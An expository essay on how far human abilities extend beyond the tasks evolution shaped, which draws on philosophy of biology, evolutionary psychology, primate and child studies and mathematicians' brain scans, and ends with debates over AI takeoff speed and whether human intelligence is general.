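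Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* uses dragonflies to separate two sources of uncertainty about what neurons detect. Certain neurons in a dragonfly fire when a small target moves across its view, and the insect then catches its prey about 95% of the time. The first uncertainty is whether the neurons detect a mosquito or the pattern of light it casts on the eye, which are different links in a causal chain. The second remains even if we agree that the neurons detect something out in the world. The mosquito is small, nutritious and free of poison, and each of these properties helped the dragonfly survive, so we still have to say which of them the neurons detect. The dispute over human tasks is mostly of the second kind, because "tracking an antelope" and "inferring a hidden cause" pick out different properties of the same event.

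Millikan proposes looking at the system that uses the signal. The frog's prey-catching system contributed to survival only when there was food in front of the frog, so the signal represents food. Artiga accepts that this rules out patterns of light, which don't feed the frog, but it doesn't settle whether the signal represents something nutritious, something small enough to swallow or something free of poison. Nicholas Agar combined the candidates and proposed that the frog represents small, dark, moving food. Artiga thinks adding every useful property in this way produces descriptions that no scientist would use.

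Neander looks instead at what triggers the mechanism. A frog's eyes and brain can't detect nutrients, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog had, so on her account the frog represents something small, dark and moving. Schulte (2012), in *How Frogs See the World*, suggests testing such proposals against the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour, and argues that Millikan's fails. Others, including Daniel Dennett, think there is no single right answer about what the frog represents, and that this isn't a problem.

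Paul Pietroski invented an animal called the kimu that shows how Millikan's approach differs from Neander's. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a pleasant brain state triggered by red things. These kimu climb a hill each morning to see something red, such as the sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because it kept kimu away from snorf. On Millikan's account, the brain state represents a place with fewer snorf. But if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk to it.

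Whatever the kimu's brain state means, the flag example shows that to predict how a mechanism will handle something new, we need to know what it responds to. Its past benefits are a poor guide. Arguments about the limits of intelligence are nearly always about new tasks, so they need Neander's kind of description. But whether a task is an evolved one depends on which successes made the ability spread. People often establish what an ability was good for in the past and then assume they know which new tasks it can handle.

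### Five tasks at three grains

The table describes five tasks at narrow, middle and broad levels, with a judgement on whether each description names an evolved task. "No" means the task is too recent. "Possibly" means it may be old enough, but we can't tell whether success at that particular task helped any ability spread. "Probably" means there is also some evidence from anatomy or other animals.

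| Task | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spear throwing | Hit an antelope with a wooden spear: possibly | Hit a target by throwing something: probably | Predict how objects will move: probably |
| Reading | Recognise the letters of an alphabet: no | Tell small shapes apart: probably | Understand signals from other people: probably |
| Chess | Choose a move under the rules of chess: no | Plan several steps ahead against an opponent: possibly | Anticipate what others will do: probably |
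| Landing on the Moon | Bring a spacecraft down safely on the Moon: no | Plan a long journey with other people: possibly | Work with others towards a goal: probably |
| Inferring a particle from collision data | Find the Higgs boson in detector records: no | Infer an unseen thing from the traces it leaves: possibly | Work out what causes what: probably |

Humans may not have evolved to throw spears specifically, even though spear throwing is the standard example of an evolved task. The oldest known piece of a wooden spear, from Clacton in England, is about 400,000 years old, and archaeologists disagree about whether people threw such early spears or thrust them. Neil Roach and colleagues argued in 2013 that the shoulder features that let humans throw hard first appeared together about two million years ago. If so, selection favoured throwing long before the oldest known spear, and the first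 missiles may have been stones.

For each of the modern tasks, the answer is "no" if the task is described narrowly and "probably" if it is described broadly. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about human evolution and still disagree about whether humans evolved to do physics, because one is describing physics narrowly and the other broadly.

A useful task description has to be broad enough to describe something that recurs and narrow enough to exclude some tasks. Hitting one particular antelope on one particular morning is too narrow, because it happens only once and selection requires problems that recur. "Process information" covers every task in the table and would cover any task that a mind could perform badly, so it is too broad.

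A "probably" in the broad column also doesn't imply one in the narrow column. Trackers looking at hoofprints and physicists searching for the Higgs boson both infer something unseen from its traces, but trackers do nothing like what the physicists did. Fewer than one in a billion proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator where physicists found the Higgs boson, produces a Higgs boson. Before announcing the discovery in 2012, they required a signal so strong that chance alone would produce it only about once in 3.5 million tries. A "no" doesn't mean that people will do a task badly either, as the speed of skilled readers shows.

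### Spaceflight and particle physics in parts

We can also divide a modern task into the abilities it requires and ask how old each one is. Spaceflight and particle physics both require people to estimate quantities, reason about causes, plan, cooperate, and use records and instruments.

Rough estimation of quantities is very old. In 1998 Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace reported training rhesus monkeys to touch pictures of one to four objects in ascending order. The monkeys could then order pairs of larger sets, of five to nine objects, without further training. Exact calculation, which navigating to the Moon depends on, seems to be different. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues reported that the Mundurukú of the Brazilian Amazon, whose language has no words for numbers above five, could compare and add large quantities approximately but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers larger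 than four or five.

Some causal reasoning is probably older than our species. In a 2004 study, Josep Call showed great apes two cups, one with food inside. The apes tended to choose the cup with food when he shook it and it rattled, and some also inferred where the food was when he shook only the empty cup and it made no sound. They had more difficulty using noises that had no causal connection with the food. Researchers still dispute whether apes think about hidden causes or only learn which sights and sounds go together. Physicists who study the Higgs boson have to think about hidden causes, because the particle decays in about 10⁻²² seconds and detectors record only what it leaves behind.

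Apes can also plan a little. Nicholas Mulcahy and Call found in 2006 that bonobos and orangutans would save a tool for up to 14 hours when they needed it to get food later. People first landed on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy proposed it, following a plan too large for any one person to remember.

Cooperation in small groups is old, and chimpanzees sometimes hunt together. But the Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, and a 2015 paper that combined two measurements of the Higgs boson's mass lists more than 5,000 authors. Most of these people never met, and their cooperation relied on contracts, universities and government agencies, which are all recent inventions in evolutionary terms.

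Stone tools go back more than two and a half million years, so making and using equipment is as good a candidate for an evolved task as any on this list. But writing is far more recent, and instruments that detect what our senses can't, such as telescopes and particle detectors, are much newer still.

The old components are mostly rough or small-scale versions of what the modern task demands. Exact numbers and written records supply much of the rest, and neither is old enough to be an adaptation. A task also doesn't count as evolved just because its components are old. These achievements don't give a value for H, the best that an unaided human can do, because no unaided person could land on the Moon or find a Higgs boson.

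### The matching problem

Breaking tasks into components assumes that we can identify an ability in living people as one that selection favoured in the past. The philosopher Subrena Smith (2019) challenges this assumption in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, arguing that evolutionary psychologists can't show that present mental mechanisms correspond to ancestral ones, descend from them and have kept their functions. She calls this the matching problem, and concludes that evolutionary psychology in its current form is impossible.

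Smith summarised the argument for a wider audience in ProSocial World's *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible* (2020). A resemblance between ancient and modern minds would not show that we inherited our mental mechanisms, because similar experiences can produce similar mechanisms in each generation. We can't observe ancestral minds, and Smith thinks we can't work out their contents from the problems our ancestors faced. For example, "evading predators" can be described as one problem or as a collection of finer problems, each of which divides further, so the danger of predators doesn't establish that selection installed a mechanism for evading them. If there is no correct way to count the mechanisms, there is also no fact about which ancient mechanism matches which modern one.

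Behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, in her view. Different mechanisms can have the same effects, so similar behaviour doesn't show that the mechanisms match. We might group behaviours by their evolved functions, but that assumes what we are trying to show. Grouping them by the mechanisms that cause them is circular if we can identify those mechanisms only by the behaviours they cause. In *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry*, Maung has since applied the argument to evolutionary explanations of mental disorders.

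The main reply, ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible*, relies largely on an example that Smith accepts. She finds it highly plausible that the eye-blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because birds and all groups of mammals have it, which suggests that they inherited it from a common ancestor. The reply argues that if comparing species can match a modern reflex to an ancient one, it can do the same for some mental abilities. Researchers have made such comparisons for spatial memory, helping others and social learning, among other things.

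Language is a harder case because no other living primate has it, so the reply relies on inference to the best explanation. Scientists rarely have direct evidence for every part of a hypothesis, and Smith accepts the evolutionary account of blinking without having seen any genes for blinking. Genetic evidence may eventually help. Rare mutations in a gene called FOXP2 disrupt the development of language, and DNA that regulates this gene changed unusually fast in the human lineage. But genes have many effects, so the change might have had nothing to do with language.

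The reply also describes a case in which the usual evidence of adaptation would mislead us. If everyone had been literate for so long that people had forgotten a time before reading, reading would look like an adaptation because it would be complex, useful and universal. Any skill that every culture now teaches, perhaps including cooking and counting, could mislead us in the same way.

Another defence of the field, *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, attributes some of the criticism to a misunderstanding. Critics often think evolutionary psychologists are proposing a separate, self-contained computer in the head for every problem, so they ask for evidence that each is isolated from the rest. Dropping that picture removes this unreasonable demand, but anyone who says what an ability evolved to do must still match the present ability with a past one.

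Smith's conclusion is too strong, because comparing species sometimes provides the evidence she asks for. But comparison works best for abilities we share with other animals, and those can't fully explain why only humans do physics. The matching problem also doesn't support the view that selection favoured one broad learning ability, because people who hold that view must also show that the ability we have now is the one that spread.

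### What limits the choice of grain

Even without direct access to ancestral minds, we can say which facts would make one description better than another. Suppose that a new genetic variant improves performance on task i by an amount Δᵢ, and that each unit of improvement on that task raises the number of surviving children by bᵢ. If the effects are small and simply add up, the variant's total advantage is

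s = b₁Δ₁ + b₂Δ₂ + … + bₙΔₙ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in tracking raises the number of surviving children by 0.2%, a 1% improvement in toolmaking raises it by 0.1%, and a 1% improvement in dealing with neighbours raises it by 0.3%. A variant that improves memory, and through it all three tasks by 1%, would raise the number by 0.6%. A variant that improves tracking alone by 2% would raise it by 0.4%. The memory variant would spread faster, and it would be misleading to say that memory evolved for tracking.

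The inherited differences among our ancestors therefore limit how broadly or narrowly we can describe a task. Selection could have favoured tracking by itself only if some inherited variants improved tracking and little else. If the available variants nearly always changed several abilities together, a broader description is more accurate. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is some evidence that variants affected several abilities, although shared schooling and health could contribute. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* treats working memory and other abilities behind this pattern as general mechanisms that let people solve problems with no precedent. The need to deal with new problems might recur even though each particular problem doesn't.

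A description of a task humans evolved to solve must also cover only what affected reproduction. For particle physics, b was zero throughout the Stone Age, so success at it can't have contributed to s, even if a variant that spread for other reasons also made its carriers better potential physicists. For the same reason, "modelling causes" is too broad a description of what selection favoured. It covers the causes of animal movements and tool breakages, which mattered to foragers, but also the forces inside an atomic nucleus, which they had no way to use.

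How far an ability extends beyond those cases depends on what the mechanism responds to, which experiments can investigate by changing one feature at a time. From the late 1960s onwards, Jörg-Peter Ewert moved strips of card in front of toads. The toads tried to catch a strip that moved lengthwise, like a worm, but mostly ignored the same strip when it moved broadside on. "Small, dark and moving" is therefore too broad a description of what toads treat as prey. Cosmides similarly used reversed rules about cassava to separate looking for cheaters from reasoning logically.

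Trained physicists draw correct conclusions from detector records, so whatever mechanisms they use can handle such inputs, at least with help from mathematics and instruments. This is good evidence of what those mechanisms can do now, but it doesn't show which ancestral successes made them spread. If the success of physics is our only evidence that selection favoured a broad ability to model causes, we can't use that ability to explain why physics succeeds.

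## Which evolved abilities make science and spaceflight possible

To explain why people can do physics, we need evidence from outside physics about which abilities selection favoured. Researchers have looked for it by studying foragers, apes, toddlers and mathematicians. They disagree about whether selection mainly favoured reasoning, learning from other people or a general ability to learn, and so about whether physics extends an evolved task or is a by-product of abilities that spread for other reasons.

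### Reasoning as a way of getting food

Apart from fruit, almost everything animals eat comes from organisms that are harmed by losing it, so prey evolve speed and armour, and plants evolve poisons. In 1987 John Tooby and the anthropologist Irven DeVore proposed that our ancestors got past these defences by reasoning about cause and effect and by working together. They called this way of life the cognitive niche. People can invent a new trap within days, but prey need many generations to evolve a defence against it.

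Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, used this idea to answer Wallace's puzzle about why foragers' brains can do mathematics. In one of his examples, Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon had smoked out an armadillo's burrow but couldn't find the animal. A hunter knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the hole and twirled it while the others listened at the ground for the noise of the knot. He then broke off the vine at the entrance and laid it along the line of the burrow to measure where to dig. They found the armadillo on the first try. Foraging can therefore reward the kind of reasoning that Wallace thought foragers had no use for.

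Pinker thinks people extend their intuitive theories of objects, forces, places, living things and other minds to new subjects by metaphor. We say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, but also that a light went from green to red. The inferences carry over too, so just as the messenger is now in Istanbul and wasn't before, the light is now red and wasn't before. Pinker doubts that people just memorise these expressions, because small children invent their own, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?" The value of a variable is logically similar to a position, and a cause is similar to a push, so a mind that can reason about positions and pushes already has some basic elements of scientific thinking.

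If Pinker is right, causal reasoning is an evolved task and physics is an extension of it. The extension takes effort, since untrained people's ideas about motion are closer to the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out, than to Newton's laws.

The genetic evidence for this account is thin. Pinker predicted that geneticists would find signs of selection on many genes that affect intelligence, language or social behaviour. He counted FOXP2, a gene whose mutations disrupt language, as an early success. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined a more diverse set of human genomes and found no evidence of recent selection on FOXP2, although selection could have acted on it earlier.

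### Learning from other people

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but deny that this explains how humans came to live almost everywhere on land. They argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat, and that people survive through cultural learning, which accumulates skills and knowledge over generations.

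One example is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 with two well-equipped ships and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups.

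The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide better evidence, because they had grown up in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and the three-pronged fishing spears called leisters. The survivors remembered these tools but could not recreate them. For about 40 years they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in nearby streams. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 with the missing tools, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew.

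Pinker also thinks that people learn a great deal from each other, and that this spreads the cost of discovery over everyone who benefits. Boyd and colleagues reply that cheap copying alone would not help a population adapt. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that the right hunting technique is worth 10 and that working it out costs 2, so someone who learns alone gains 8. In one generation out of 20, the environment changes and the old technique becomes worthless. The first person to copy others gains 9.5 on average (95% of 10), so the tendency to copy spreads. But copiers then increasingly copy one another, and more of what they copy is out of date. If a fraction p of people copy, the average share of people with the right technique settles at

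q = (1 − p) / (1 − 0.95p).

Copying stops spreading when it yields the same average gain as learning alone, which is when 10 × 0.95 × q = 8. This happens when about 79% of people copy. Everyone then gains 8 on average, as they would if nobody copied.

Copying raises the average only if it also improves what people can copy. Boyd and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. People can work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy otherwise. They can improve an inherited bow slightly, which is easier than designing one from nothing. They can also copy whoever is most successful, without knowing which of that person's habits matter.

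People can therefore end up with good tools that they don't understand. Maxime Derex and colleagues, including Boyd, tested this in a 2019 experiment with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. Participants tried to make the wheel roll faster by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in chains of five people. Each person had five attempts, and everyone after the first saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The wheels got faster along the chains, but people did not get better at predicting which of two wheels would roll faster. In another version, participants could also pass on a written theory, but this did not speed up progress because most theories covered only one of the two things that mattered: how far the weights were from the centre and how evenly they balanced. People who inherited such a theory explored fewer arrangements.

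A wheel with four movable weights is unusually easy to improve by trial and error, and the participants could test each change within seconds. The experiment is therefore a much better model of how people improved kayaks than of how they found the Higgs boson. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson from a theory long before they detected it, and they could not have found it by making small changes to something that already worked. Understanding causes must matter more in physics than it did in this experiment, even though every physicist gets most of that understanding from other people.

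*The origins of human cumulative culture* takes the cultural view further by proposing that advanced human cognitive abilities evolved because selection favoured passing on culture efficiently, so they are consequences of culture as well as causes of it. If the evolved task is learning from others, studying physics is an extension of it, because students acquire difficult skills from teachers, as young hunters do. Discovering new physics is more of a by-product, since our ancestors could successfully copy seal hunters without finding out what matter is made of.

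### Toddlers and apes

Small children should already outperform apes on physical problems if selection mainly improved human reasoning about the physical world, and on social problems if it mainly improved learning from others. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 children aged about two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on a set of tests that took around five hours. The physical tasks included finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using a tool. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a solution.

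On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees succeeded about 68% of the time and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes about half as often. When an experimenter demonstrated how to open a plastic tube with a reward inside, the children tended to copy the method, while the apes tried to break the tube or pull out the contents with their teeth.

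These results fit the cultural niche better than the cognitive niche, but the comparison favoured the children. In a 2008 letter, Frans de Waal and colleagues objected that the experimenters were human, so only the children were dealing with their own species. Many of the apes were adults, while the children's physical reasoning was still developing. Human adults can solve physical problems that no chimpanzee can, and this experiment can't show how much of that later advantage comes from better reasoning and how much from years of instruction.

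### Thinking skills as inventions

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture provides some of the skills we use to learn, as well as what we learn. She thinks children acquire imitation, language and the ability to work out what other people are thinking largely from those around them, much as they learn to read. In her view, genetic evolution contributed smaller changes, including a friendlier temperament, more attention to faces and voices, and more powerful general mechanisms for learning and memory. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes a similar approach, which starts with a mind much like a chimpanzee's and adds small changes in social tolerance, self-control, attention and working memory. These changes allow people to build environments that teach new mental skills, including mathematics.

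Deaf people in Nicaragua developed a new sign language after schools brought deaf children together in the late 1970s and 1980s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that the earliest signers, by then adults, had few signs for thinking and knowing. The earliest signers often failed to predict what someone with a false belief would do, while younger signers, who had more of these signs, usually succeeded. Two years later, the older signers had learned more of the signs and did better. This suggests that understanding false beliefs depends partly on learning to talk about them.

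The same case is a problem for Heyes's view of language. Nobody taught the children a grammar, but successive groups of them made the signing more complex. Pinker thinks language has its own evolved basis partly because humans can develop one without an established community of speakers. Even if Heyes is wrong about language, she may be right about other thinking skills.

If she is right about most of them, physics is a by-product of general learning mechanisms that culture has trained in unusual ways. Even skills that look basic to human thought might be too recent for natural selection to have shaped.

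### Selection for general intelligence

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik proposed in 2017 that selection has favoured general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve many kinds of problems, in many animals, including humans. They argued that social learning helps this ability to evolve, because young animals surrounded by skilled adults get more use from a brain that needs a lot of energy. On their view, a skill can look specialised in adults even though they acquired it through general learning and practised it until it became automatic, as people do with reading.

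Much of the evidence comes from correlations between tests. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks and found that mice that did well on one tended to do well on the others. A single factor accounted for 38% of the variation in their scores. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues tested 99 chimpanzees and estimated that about half of the variation in a general score was heritable. Natural selection can change a trait only if some of its variation is heritable.

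Other data fit the proposal less well. In 2010, Herrmann and colleagues reanalyzed their chimpanzees' and toddlers' test scores and found no single factor behind all of them. Spatial ability was a separate factor in both species, and the children also had separate factors for physical and social skills.

The journal published 28 commentaries alongside the 2017 article. Some critics disputed the evidence for general intelligence in animals, and others objected that positive correlations don't establish a general ability. Han van der Maas and colleagues had shown in 2006 that the correlations can arise without one if separate abilities help each other develop. For example, a good memory helps a child learn words, and knowing more words makes it easier to remember instructions.

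If selection favoured a general ability to solve new problems, then physics is another use of that ability. But correlations in living animals show at most how abilities are connected now. We can't tell from them whether ancestors with more general intelligence had more children because they could handle new problems or because they were slightly better at finding food, judging rivals and remembering places.

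### The brains of mathematicians

If advanced mathematics relies on the same brain areas as rough judgements of quantity, it may be a new use of that older ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky has suggested that mathematics grew out of language instead.

Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics of similar standing. The participants heard short statements about algebra, analysis, geometry, topology, or history and nature, and had four seconds to think before classifying each as true, false or meaningless. The mathematicians classified 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the non-mathematical ones correctly. The other academics got 64% of the non-mathematical statements right but only 37% of the mathematical ones, where guessing would have given 33%.

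In mathematicians, all four kinds of mathematics activated much the same areas on both sides of the brain, towards the front, near the top and on the underside. These areas lay almost entirely outside those that handle language and general knowledge, but they overlapped with areas that respond to numbers and simple calculation in everyone. Some of them also become active during many kinds of difficult task, so Amalric and Dehaene compared easy mathematical statements with difficult non-mathematical ones. These areas still responded more strongly to the mathematics. *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* (Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene, 2018) reports a similar pattern in blind mathematicians, so these areas can develop their role in mathematics without visual experience.

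The experiments support the idea that mathematics builds on an old sense of number and space, as reading builds on older visual abilities. They don't show that language is unnecessary for learning mathematics, because every participant had learned it partly from lectures and books. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the 2016 study said it was also unclear whether learning arithmetic lays the foundation for higher mathematics or becoming a mathematician changes how someone does arithmetic. Scanning people before and after they learn advanced mathematics would help settle this.

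The results fit Pinker's account of how people extend old abilities to new subjects, but are also compatible with much of the cultural account. Natural selection may have given people a rough sense of quantity, and culture may have added everything from exact numbers to topology.

### A person, a team or a civilisation

All these theories concern individual abilities, but landing on the Moon takes many people working together. Even a machine much simpler than a spacecraft can be too hard for one person to build alone. In 2009 the designer Thomas Thwaites set out to make an electric toaster from raw materials, including iron ore that he smelted himself. It took him about nine months, even with expert advice and modern transport, and the toaster worked for only a few seconds when he plugged it into the mains.

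Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that people who look only at individual brains exaggerate how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees those brains explain. Early humans presumably had much the same potential as we do to learn mathematics and science, but nobody around them could teach these subjects. Most of the growth in technology came thousands of years later, as people exchanged knowledge, recorded it in books, and used telescopes and other instruments to discover more. In Vinding's view, this growth came largely from interaction between people.

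Individual ability still matters. Newton had access to roughly the same books and instruments as other scholars of his time, but he did far more with them than almost anyone else. On some tasks, adding people helps little. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. He won after 62 moves, although he later said he had followed their public discussion.

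Anyone comparing humans with AI should therefore specify whether they mean a person with no tools, a person with a computer and a library, a research team or a whole civilisation, because these have very different abilities. Someone who argues that AI is less capable than humans because it can't run a space programme by itself is comparing it with a civilisation, and every individual human would fail the same test. An AI system that outperforms every individual physicist on exam questions may still be unable to replace the thousands of people who build and operate a particle accelerator.

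The AI side of the comparison is just as ambiguous, since it could be a single copy of a system or thousands of copies that divide up the work. Systems that learn from human writing also start with much of what civilisation has recorded, so we can't infer from their performance what they could have worked out alone. Comparing a chatbot with a physicist who has no books would be like comparing Amundsen, who had learned Arctic survival skills from the Netsilik, with Franklin, who hadn't. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same time, money, tools and access to existing knowledge.

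Vinding concludes that improving a single machine's "brain" is unlikely to produce a sudden leap like the one between chimpanzees and modern humans, since the human leap also needed culture and technology. This is a good reason not to credit the human leap to a better brain alone, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress from AI, because copies of an AI system can exchange information much faster than people can and don't need 20 years of schooling before they start work.

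### The leap from apes to humans as evidence about AI

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six to eight million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. The human brain has since grown to about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an AI safety research institute, sees this as evidence that a modest change in a mind's design can enormously increase what it can do. AI might therefore also improve very suddenly at some point.

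In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published an influential reply, which Ngo (2020) quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argues that evolution did not select chimpanzees mainly for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Chimpanzees need some of the same abilities, but their daily tasks are different enough that fairly simple changes might have made them much better at technology. Once conditions changed and these abilities mattered more, selection could improve them quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful all along, so they should find most of the simple improvements as they go. On this view, the human leap shows what can happen when a process starts improving something it had neglected, so it is weak evidence about systems that people have been optimising directly for usefulness.

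Christiano adds that selection acts mainly on individuals, who may gain little from passing on knowledge that helps the whole group. His claim gets some support from the model in which copiers spread until they lose their advantage, since culture doesn't automatically make that population better adapted. But Pinker argues that someone who teaches a friend to fish still knows how to fish, and the friend may return the favour, so a person can lose little and benefit from sharing knowledge.

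Ngo examines two assumptions behind Christiano's argument. He gives a probability of roughly 50% to the first, that simple changes would have made apes or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and roughly 30% to the second, that people will continually make every simple but powerful improvement to AI.

Ngo considered why other animals lack advanced cultural skills, such as language and teaching. He gave a 45% probability to the explanation that best fits Christiano's view, that selection did not directly favour these skills. He gave 40% to the skills not being very useful until a species is already good at other kinds of thinking, and 15% to their being too complex for a species to acquire before then. Either of the last two explanations would make sudden progress in AI more likely, because a system might gain little from some skill until its other abilities reached a certain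 level.

This could happen through small improvements in how accurately people copy skills. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − p) people, counting its inventor. That is 10 people at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. When accuracy is already high, a small improvement can therefore give people far more time to build on each invention. Ngo also finds it hard to see why selection would not have favored culture, given its benefits, since many animals have evolved to help one another despite similar problems of trust, often starting with their relatives.

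Ngo doubts that AI researchers will notice every important improvement. Many turned away from neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* described the limits of simple ones. Ngo also suspects that nobody looking at chimpanzees would have predicted how much they stood to gain from cultural learning without having seen an example of it. Researchers understand little of what goes on inside the networks they train, which makes oversights more likely. They may also be unable to train directly for the abilities they want, and instead train on whatever they can measure and hope that useful abilities emerge. Their work would then resemble natural selection more than Christiano assumes. If an idea works better with more computing power, finding it later will cause a larger jump.

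A commenter in the Alignment Forum thread *Are there simple changes to chimps* thought the answer to the question about apes was obviously yes, since humans evolved from apes somehow. The commenter thought the real question was whether people would fail to find such changes in AI. That is the more important question, but human evolution doesn't show that the changes were simple, because it took millions of years and many small changes could have contributed.

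Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in 2021 that, whatever evolution was selecting for, humans prove that minds of this kind are possible. Selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people produced brains that could also design nuclear reactors, with relatively few genetic changes. He concluded that there must be ways to gain competence in many areas at once, and that AI developers might come across one of them. He accused Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default and then explaining away the main counterexample. He agreed that AI might become general at an earlier and cruder stage than our ancestors did, but didn't think this guaranteed several years of gradual change afterwards.

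Yudkowsky is right that Christiano's argument can't rule out a sudden jump, since it only removes a reason to expect one. But the human case is weaker evidence for a jump than Yudkowsky suggests, because much of the increase in human abilities came from culture, long after our brains reached their present size. Yudkowsky could correctly reply that even 10,000 years of culture is an instant on the timescale of evolution. But those years span hundreds of human generations of mostly gradual improvement, so whether the change was sudden depends on the timescale we use.

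This dispute is about how quickly AI will improve, and both sides expect it to become much more capable than humans. If Christiano is right that selection for the relevant abilities was recent and mostly indirect, it probably left humans well short of the best possible performance in science and engineering.

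## The argument that human intelligence is specialised, not general

Some researchers think humans fall far short of the best possible performance at most tasks, because evolution fitted us to a small range of them. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. His main example was chess, which he thinks people play badly because they can't explore possible moves quickly enough or hold enough of them in memory.

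Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning about. But he called human brains "extremely general" and accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

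### Four steps to a specialised mind

LeCun and three co-authors gave a fuller version of the argument in February 2026, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They distinguish two things people mean when they call humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can train for any speciality, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They consider both ideas circular, because each defines generality by what humans do, so humans count as general by definition.

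Their own argument has roughly four steps:

1. Evolution shaped human abilities, including the ability to learn new skills, for tasks that mattered to survival in the physical world.
2. People are excellent at learning tasks in this range, but can't reach a high level at many tasks outside it.
3. An intelligence is general only if it can reach a high level at any task.
4. So human intelligence is not general.

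Most of their evidence is for step 2. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. They also point out that an educated adult can't play like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. That shows how little one person can do without special training, but it doesn't show that people can't train for these things, because grandmasters and Beethoven are human too.

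Another of their examples is echolocation, which many animals, including bats, do far better than people. But people can learn some echolocation. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and in 2021 Liam Norman, Lore Thaler and colleagues reported teaching the skill to blind and sighted adults in ten weeks.

Step 1 is vague, because Goldfeder and colleagues don't explain how to tell which tasks are in the evolved range. They are inconsistent about step 2. In one place they write that people can't adapt well to "many tasks" outside the range, which is hard to deny, but in another they write that people are "completely incapable" of performing tasks outside it, which is a much stronger claim. Step 3 is a claim about what "general" means, and many people who call human intelligence general would reject it.

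### What the argument implies for AI

Goldfeder and colleagues expect machines to surpass people, but they object to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the goal of AI research. If AGI means a system that can do anything computable, they think nobody can build it with finite resources. If it means a system that can do whatever humans can do, they think "general" is the wrong word and the goal is too modest.

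They propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They expect specialists to perform best, and their main example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In their view, an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either task.

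LeCun takes the same position in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He thinks this will require new ideas and not just larger versions of current systems, but that is a prediction about how it will happen and how long it will take. Anyone who cites him to show that AI can't surpass people has misunderstood him.

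Most people would call a system general if it could learn to beat humans at everything they do and then learn other useful things as well. So part of the dispute is about what "general" means. The rest is a substantive disagreement about how far human abilities extend beyond the tasks that shaped them, and whether a single system can be good at very different things.

### Older versions

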